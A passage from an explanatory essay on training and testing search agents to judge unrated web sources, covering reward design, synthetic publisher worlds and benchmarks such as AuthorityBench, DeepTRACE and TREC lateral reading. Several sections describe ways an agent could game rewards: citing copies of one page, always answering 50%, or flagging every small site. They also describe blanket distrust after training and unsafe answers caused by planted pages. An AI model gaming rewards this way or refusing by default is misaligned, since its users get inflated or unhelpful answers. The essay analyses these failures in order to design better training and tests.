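None of the training examples described a shop as good or bad, so the models must have picked up the pattern from the pairings. A model could learn to distrust small sites in the same way if its training examples mostly pair them with wrong answers. Song and colleagues didn't test whether a preference spreads from one unfamiliar name to others.

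Developers should balance names and page designs across the training examples, but keep real differences in accuracy between kinds of source. If registered pharmacies are more accurate about doses than anonymous shops, examples that show both as equally accurate would teach the model to ignore the difference.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more common. Developers often reward search agents only for a correct final answer, which an agent can sometimes give without judging any source. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model could answer 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an earlier search test, without tools.

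Su and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model depend more on trust labels, even when the labels aren't part of the reward. Swapping the labels changed 10.5% of an eight-billion-parameter model's confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after. Adding rewards for using the labels well made no clear difference in the main test on a four-billion-parameter model.

Changing the training examples worked better. Each claim appeared once with its original labels and once with swapped labels, and the correct verdict stayed the same. In the smaller model, this reduced verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings. Verdict changes also fell when the researchers replaced every label with "unknown", which they hadn't done in training. This last result is the most relevant to unrated sources. However, the method had no detectable benefit in the larger model.

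The rule that labels should never affect the verdict is debatable, since a source's reliability can reasonably settle a conflict between two pages. But most of the smaller model's switches between "supported" and "refuted" happened when the swap lowered the labels of all the trusted sources at once. Lower trust in all the evidence may justify withholding a verdict, but not reversing it.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, reward an agent for how it uses its sources. They examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had already passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that shared an origin as if they were separate support. Their reward model, a model trained to grade answers, makes up to six checks in order:

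1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two documents support it?
3. Do those documents have independent origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict?
5. Does it say which source makes each conflicting claim or, if the sources agree, avoid overstating what they show?
6. If there is a conflict, does it weigh the sources' authority, dates and consistency properly?

An answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The reward is (grade − 1) ÷ 6. Training on this reward raised the average grade on 512 questions from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by a separate model. Much of the gain came from learning to cite sources at all, as the number of answers that failed this first check fell from 186 to 20. A third of the answers still failed the check for independence.

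This reward could teach the agent to cite copies of the same page when sources are scarce. If only one page covers a subject, an honest answer fails the second check and earns at most 0.17. If the agent also linked to a copy of the page, it would get as far as the third check and earn 0.33, although the copy adds no evidence. A better reward would give full marks for saying that only one source exists. The documents also come labeled with an authority level, so the agent doesn't learn to judge the authority of an unknown publisher.

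Other rewards focus on honest citation. *SOAR* (2026) rewards an agent when the source it declares matches the evidence it used, and *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives correct answers an extra reward when the reasoning is well supported. Both discourage invented support, but an agent could still earn these rewards by faithfully citing an unreliable page that happened to be right.

### A training task with invented publishers

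An agent also has to learn how much confidence a source justifies, and models can get this wrong even when they are given the source's accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a prediction from a source with a stated accuracy. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is never right rules out the answer it gives. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in each case.

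A training task could directly reward the right amount of confidence. The task below is a proposal, not a published experiment. Shah and Ozgur also had a complete record of the truth for the artificial webs in *The Synthetic Web*, but they used those webs to test agents rather than train them.

1. A program invents a small world and lists everything that is true in it.
2. It creates publishers with new names and gives each an accuracy for each subject. A boiler shop might be right about parts 95% of the time but about its competitors only 40% of the time.
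3. The publishers produce articles. Some copy each other or change their names, and some have archives that the agent can check against the world's official records.
4. The agent receives a claim from one publisher, searches as it likes, and gives a probability that the claim is true.
5. The program compares the probability with its list and calculates the reward.

Each new world has new publishers, so memorising names doesn't help. The program assigns names, designs and writing styles at random, because these shouldn't affect what the agent believes. Useful clues, such as earlier claims that proved right, still predict accuracy.

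The reward for each claim could be 1 − (stated probability − truth)², where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose half the publishers are right 95% of the time and the other half 45%, so that 70% of all claims are true.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Calls every claim false | 0.30 |
| Calls every claim true | 0.70 |
| Always says 50% | 0.75 |
| Always says 70% | 0.79 |
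| Finds out which publishers are accurate and says 95% or 45% | 0.85 |

The agent scores highest by telling the publishers apart, but only 0.06 points higher than if it always said 70%. If searching lowers its score by more than that, the agent will learn not to search. Developers would have to keep the deduction for searching small or include larger differences between publishers. Official records would help too, because an agent that confirms a claim in the council's minutes can earn almost the full point.

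### How the training could go wrong

The program can score a probability by itself because it has the correct answer. Developers would probably need a language model to grade written answers, and it might give higher grades to answers that cite governments and famous newspapers, in which case the agent would learn to cite them.

Hiding the names from the grader would reduce this risk. Song and colleagues used a model to judge search results without names, and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But a grader that can't see the names can't check whether the agent identified the publisher correctly, so a program should check that against the world's records.

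An agent might also learn clues that work only in the invented world. If the program gives street addresses only to accurate publishers, the agent will trust any site with an address, including a fraudulent shop. Or it might learn to recognise the style of the model that writes the false articles. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added documents to real search results, so they made the additions resemble the surrounding pages, put them in random positions, and kept the number of additions the same across types of example.

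An agent trained in worlds where 40% of small sites are unreliable may also expect 40% of real village history societies to be unreliable. Developers should vary this share between worlds. They could also end the training with real claims from obscure sites, such as reports of council votes, that official records later confirmed or refuted.

Training could also produce blanket distrust. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the larger model answered "not enough information" on 16% of claims before reinforcement learning and 26% after, while its accuracy fell slightly. In the proposed task, an agent could learn to always answer 50%, because that scores 0.75 without any research.

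Some training worlds should therefore contain small publishers that are usually accurate. If they are right 95% of the time, an agent that gives their claims a 95% probability earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that gives them 50% still earns 0.75. Developers should also include questions that only an obscure page can answer, such as the depth of a well listed in a single catalogue, so that an agent loses reward if it skips every site it doesn't recognise.

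## Testing whether an agent's judgment is good

After training an agent to judge unknown sources, a developer needs to test whether its judgment improved. Most tests of language models come with an answer key, but for a site that nobody has rated, somebody first has to decide what the right answer is.

### What counts as a right answer

The easiest way to test an agent's judgment is to compare it with a list of published ratings. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studies how models that read images judge news outlets, treats agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check as alignment with one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet. This is sensible because few researchers have tested ratings against fact-checked articles. Ratings also can't cover sources with no track record, which matter most here. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models find information, scores a site's credibility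 only if Media Bias/Fact Check has rated it, so the score doesn't measure how well a model chose among unrated sites.

Test designers can instead compare the agent with trained people, who can research a site that no rater has covered. The comparison shows whether the agent looked for the right things, such as who funds the site. But if the people and the agent both trust a convincing fake, the test counts the agent's mistake as a correct answer.

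The most direct test is to compare the agent's confidence in a source's claims with whether those claims turn out to be true. A single claim shows very little, because even a careful agent will sometimes trust a source that is wrong, but over hundreds of claims a designer can see whether the agent's confidence matched the results. However, the test leaves out claims that nobody can settle, such as which café is the friendliest in Wales, so the claims it covers, such as how a council voted, aren't typical of all claims.

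Even a careful answer key contains mistakes. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 apparent errors by a program that detects contradictory evidence and found that the answer key was wrong or out of date in 28 of them.

### Swapping the source and keeping the claim

Developers can use the same method as the source-preference experiments, which keep the claim fixed and change the name of its source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 132 real news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, then told it what figure a news site gave and asked what it thought now. The figure was either correct or a third, half, twice or three times the true one.

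Each of three popularity levels had equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites, so the researchers could separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity. They compared trials with the same question and the same figure, and counted how often the model changed its answer more for the more reliable site. A model that ignored reliability would do so 50% of the time. All 13 models scored 51% or 52%. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models did no better on this measure, but the newest model tested was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

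Part of the problem was that the models didn't use their own opinions of the sites. When the researchers had them rate each site first, the models' ratings correlated with experts' scores at 0.41. The size of the models' changes correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the experts' scores.

The low scores may make the models look worse than they are. A news site's general rating is weak evidence of whether it has an Angolan school statistic right, so a careful reader might also give the rating little weight. The researchers varied accuracy separately from the ratings, so figures from the reliable sites were no more accurate than those from the other sites. The experiment therefore can't show whether trusting the better site would have led to better answers.

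To test an agent on unknown sources, the designer could invent the sources' names and vary the evidence about each one. In one version, the agent learns that seven of a site's eight earlier claims on the subject proved right, and in another that only two did. The agent's confidence should differ a good deal between these versions, but it should barely change when the designer alters only the site's name or page design. A test needs both comparisons because an agent that ignores sources completely would pass the second.

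A test should also let the agent answer that it trusts nobody. One prompt in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asks a model which of several disagreeing analysts in a workplace chat it would rely on most, and allows only one name as the answer. The answer shows which analyst the model prefers, but not whether it trusts that analyst a lot or only slightly more than the rest.

### Using sites the model can't remember

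A model may rate a site accurately because it remembers the site's reputation. Designers can prevent this by choosing sites that opened after the model's training ended, as Eldifrawi and colleagues did for 30 of their 60 test sites. They also gave Llama 3.3 the text of articles from all 60 sites and asked where the articles came from, and the model couldn't identify the sites.

The study also tested an earlier method that relies more on a model's existing knowledge. This method correctly graded the factual accuracy of about 85% of all the sites, but most of its errors were on the 30 new ones. A test with only established sites would have hidden this weakness.

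An agent can still look up a recently founded site. If the answer key comes from Media Bias/Fact Check, the agent may find the rating and repeat it. Designers should block the raters' pages during the test. They also need to replace the sites regularly, because the next model's training data may include text about the current ones.

### Waiting for claims to be settled

The next design is a proposal. Suppose that in January a developer collects 200 claims from unrated sites, each with a date by which some record should settle it, such as a council's vote in March or the reopening of a road in April. The agent researches each claim and gives a probability that it is true. In the summer, the developer compares the probabilities with the records.

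The developer should pick claims at random, before anyone knows the outcome, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look false. The developer should also report how many claims were never settled. Suppose 160 of 200 claims are settled, and 112 of those, or 70%, are true. The true share of all 200 could then be anywhere from 56%, if the other 40 are all false, to 76%, if they are all true.

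This test is hard to reuse. A later agent could find the outcome with a single search, so it would have to work from saved copies of the January pages. Even then, if its model finished training in the autumn, the training data may include the outcome. Developers who want to compare models over several years would need to collect new claims each time.

### Placing unreliable pages among the results

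*SafeSearch* (2025) tests what agents do when a search returns an unreliable page. Language models invent the test cases, generate a website for each, and grade the answers for safety and helpfulness. The tests found that unreliable pages can lead agents to give unsafe answers. The researchers deliberately looked for failures, so the results show how badly an agent can behave rather than how it behaves in an ordinary search.

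Grading helpfulness as well as safety is a good idea, since an agent can look safe by saying nothing useful. But a test that plants only false pages will still favour an agent that distrusts every unknown site. In half the trials, the planted page should therefore be true, look like the false ones, and be the only page with the answer, so that an agent that skips it has wrongly distrusted a true page.

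The same problem affects how graders count warnings. For their study of invented claims, Guerra and colleagues had a model label each cited source as "clear" or "flagged". Any reservation near the citation counted as a flag, including a remark that the site wasn't official. This works when every page is false, but on a test that mixes true and false pages, an agent could flag every false page by writing "not an official source" beside every small site. The designer should therefore also count warnings on true claims.

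### What existing benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed test that many developers can run to compare their results. AuthorityBench, by Yao and colleagues, uses popularity as a stand-in for authority. It ranks web domains by PageRank. It also scores 22,000 basketball players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about them, which for a film measures fame.

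The scores for web domains can be misleading too. On a scale from 0 to 9, the collection's 34 social media sites average 6.0, while its 378 government sites average 5.7. The education department of China's Xinjiang region scores 2, so Qwen3-32B's rating of 9 counted as a seven-point error, although Yao and colleagues think the model was right. They also acknowledge that PageRank can undervalue new sources and respected specialist blogs. An agent that judges small sites well could therefore do badly on this test.

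Another part of AuthorityBench measures whether answers are correct, using 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, each with ten web pages from sites with high and low PageRank. Five models that used all ten pages got 51% to 58% right, hardly better than guessing. When they first scored the pages' addresses for authority and used only the few with the highest scores, accuracy rose by 13 to 18 percentage points at each model's best setting. Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which low-authority sites often spread errors, so the gain may be smaller for a question about a boiler part.

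*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also measures authority by popularity, using Tranco, a ranking of the web's most popular sites. It reports that agents prefer to cite more authoritative sites, but this finding is better read as a preference for popular sites.

One test from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an American series of shared tests for search technology, comes closer to measuring how an agent investigates a source. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke describe it in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*. For each of 50 news articles, programs wrote ten questions that a reader should ask before trusting the article. In a separate task, programs searched 87 million web documents for answers. Assessors graded the questions from −1 to 4, where 3 meant that the answer could reverse a reader's opinion of the article. The best program's questions averaged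 2.8. GPT-4's averaged 1.9 when it was given the assessors' instructions, and 2.1 when it was also given examples.

The 2025 test, DRAGUN, required a 250-word report on what a reader should know about an article. For each of 30 articles, assessors trained in lateral reading researched the publisher, the author and the main claims. They listed up to ten questions with short answers, and a report earned points for each answer it covered. According to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026), the submitted reports fully covered 5% of the expected answers, partly covered 8% and contradicted fewer than 1%. They omitted most of the expected answers, partly because of the 250-word limit.

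The TREC organisers don't ask for a verdict in either test, because they want to help readers judge for themselves. The tests can therefore show whether an agent finds the important facts, but not whether it trusts a source the right amount. Few of the articles come from unrated outlets, only two of the 50 in 2024 and four of the 30 in 2025. One expected answer in DRAGUN, taken from Media Bias/Fact Check, is that The Verge, a technology news site, has "high credibility". An agent could earn those points by copying the rating, which it couldn't do for the three-month-old council site.

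Other tests check an answer against its own sources. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, one recording which sources each statement cites and the other recording which sources support it. Comparing the grids gives the share of citations that are accurate. For agents that write long research reports, that share ranged from 40% to 80%.

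Neither grid records whether a source is credible. If an answer repeats a clinic's false claim about its infection rate and links to the clinic's page, DeepTRACE counts the citation as accurate.

*ConflictScore* measures whether an answer acknowledges that its documents disagree, but it gives every document equal weight. Suppose nine copies of a false post support a claim and the council's minutes contradict it. One of *ConflictScore*'s two measures, on which lower is better, is the share of these ten documents that contradict the claim. The score here is 0.1, so the false claim looks nearly undisputed.

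An August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, found that no benchmark checked the whole chain from a claim to its citation, then to the cited passage and the source's reliability. For the clinic, a full test would check whether the link works, whether the page gives the infection rate, and whether the clinic is a good source for it. DeepTRACE does not check the last of these.

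More recent benchmarks leave the same gap. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores how much of a subject a report covers, and the best of 16 agents covered 57%. Its answer key was built from Wikipedia, so a fact that appears only in a catalogue of a county's wells would earn no credit. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) scores correct answers, report quality and citation accuracy. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (November 2026) still described citation audits as tests of whether sources support the claims that cite them.

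### Scoring agents on 100 claims

Suppose a designer has 100 claims from unknown sources and later learns that 70 are true. Each agent gives every claim a probability of being true and relies on those it puts above 50%. The designer counts how often each agent relies on false claims and how often it fails to rely on true ones. The designer also calculates each agent's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The proposed training task used 1 minus this score as its reward.

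The agent that tells sources apart gives 60 claims a 90% chance of being true, and 54 of them are. It gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of them are true. Its probabilities therefore match the share of true claims in each group. The average squared gap between probability and outcome is 0.09 in the first group, 0.24 in the second, and 0.15 overall.

| What the agent does | Misplaced trust | Misplaced distrust | Brier score |
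|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts every source and says 10% | 0 | 70 | 0.57 |
| Trusts every source and says 90% | 30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 70% every time | 30 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Tells sources apart and says 90% or 40% | 6 | 16 | 0.15 |
| Sorts claims the same way but says 100% or 0% | 6 | 16 | 0.22 |

The agent in the last row ties with the one above it for the fewest mistakes, but its Brier score is slightly worse than that of an agent that always says 70%. It receives a full-point penalty for each of its 22 mistakes because it was certain each time. A designer would need both the Brier score and the number of mistakes to see that the agent can tell sources apart but is overconfident.

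The proportion of true claims also affects the scores. The trusting agent does much better than the distrustful one because most of the claims are true. If only 30 were true, their Brier scores would swap. A test made mostly of planted falsehoods therefore favours a suspicious agent, regardless of its skill.

The ranking can also change when one mistake is worse than the other. If relying on a false claim does four times as much harm as missing a true one, the trusting agent loses 120 points, the distrustful agent loses 70, and the agent that tells sources apart loses 40.

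### How many claims it takes to judge a newcomer

Suppose good sites are right 90% of the time and mediocre ones 70%. A designer checks 25 claims from a new site and calls it good if at least 21 are right. About 90% of good sites would pass, and so would about 9% of mediocre ones. With 28 claims and a pass mark of 24, only 5% of mediocre sites would pass, but 14% of good ones would fail. The designer therefore needs to check roughly 25 to 30 claims to tell the two kinds of site apart with reasonable confidence. If the mediocre sites were right 80% of the time, it would take about 80 claims.

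Checking only eight claims gives much weaker evidence. A good site gets exactly seven out of eight right 38% of the time, and a mediocre one does so 20% of the time, so that score only roughly doubles the odds that a site is good.

An agent answering one question will rarely check 25 claims from the same new source. It usually can't tell from the record whether the three-month-old council site is good or mediocre, so it should keep a moderate estimate and focus on checking the claim the user asked about. An agent that saves the results of its checks could reach 25 after many questions, if users keep asking about the same town.

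Labelling 50 new sites as good or mediocre would take at least 1,250 checked claims. It is much less work to check one claim from each of 100 sites and score the agent's judgments against whether those claims were true, which doesn't require labelling the sites.

Even then, small differences between agents are weak evidence that one judges better than another. The agent that tells sources apart wrongly distrusted 16 of the 70 true claims, or 23%. With a sample this small, its underlying rate of misplaced distrust could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

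### How a test can mislead

An agent may score well because it remembers the answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new questions from the World Bank's data and an American opinion survey. An agent with live search may also find a fact-check by searching for a distinctive sentence from the test page. Designers should read the agent's search history and exclude from the score any claim whose answer the agent found this way.

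Graders can also mislead. DRAGUN's organisers built an automatic grader from a language model, and it put about 94% of pairs of programs in the same order as the human assessors did. It agreed with them on 87% of individual answers, but the assessors had marked 86% of the answers as missing from the report, so a grader that marked every answer as missing would have agreed almost as often. The automatic grader is therefore useful for ranking programs but much less dependable for judging a single report.

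A grader that shares the agent's preference for famous newspapers can distort both training and testing. A designer can check for this by swapping the source names in an answer, keeping the evidence the same, and having the grader grade it again. If the grade changes, the grader is responding to the names.

The grader's instructions also affect whether a test measures good judgment. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to score whether an answer "APPEARS credible" and to ignore whether the content is correct. Such a score may help researchers study persuasive manipulation, but it would reward confident mistakes if used to measure judgment.

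Finally, a test can go out of date when dishonest publishers learn which clues agents use. Suppose 80% of honest shops and 10% of fraudulent ones name a manager whom an outside page confirms. Finding a confirmed manager then multiplies the odds that a shop is honest by eight. If fraudsters start planting outside pages and 70% of their shops have a confirmed manager, the same clue multiplies the odds by only 1.14. An agent that relies on this clue will still score well on a test built from last year's pages, but fraudulent shops will fool it on the live web.

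Designers can detect this by running the agent on newly collected sites every few months and comparing the scores with the old ones. They could also ask someone who knows which clues the agent relies on most to build fake sites that have all of them.
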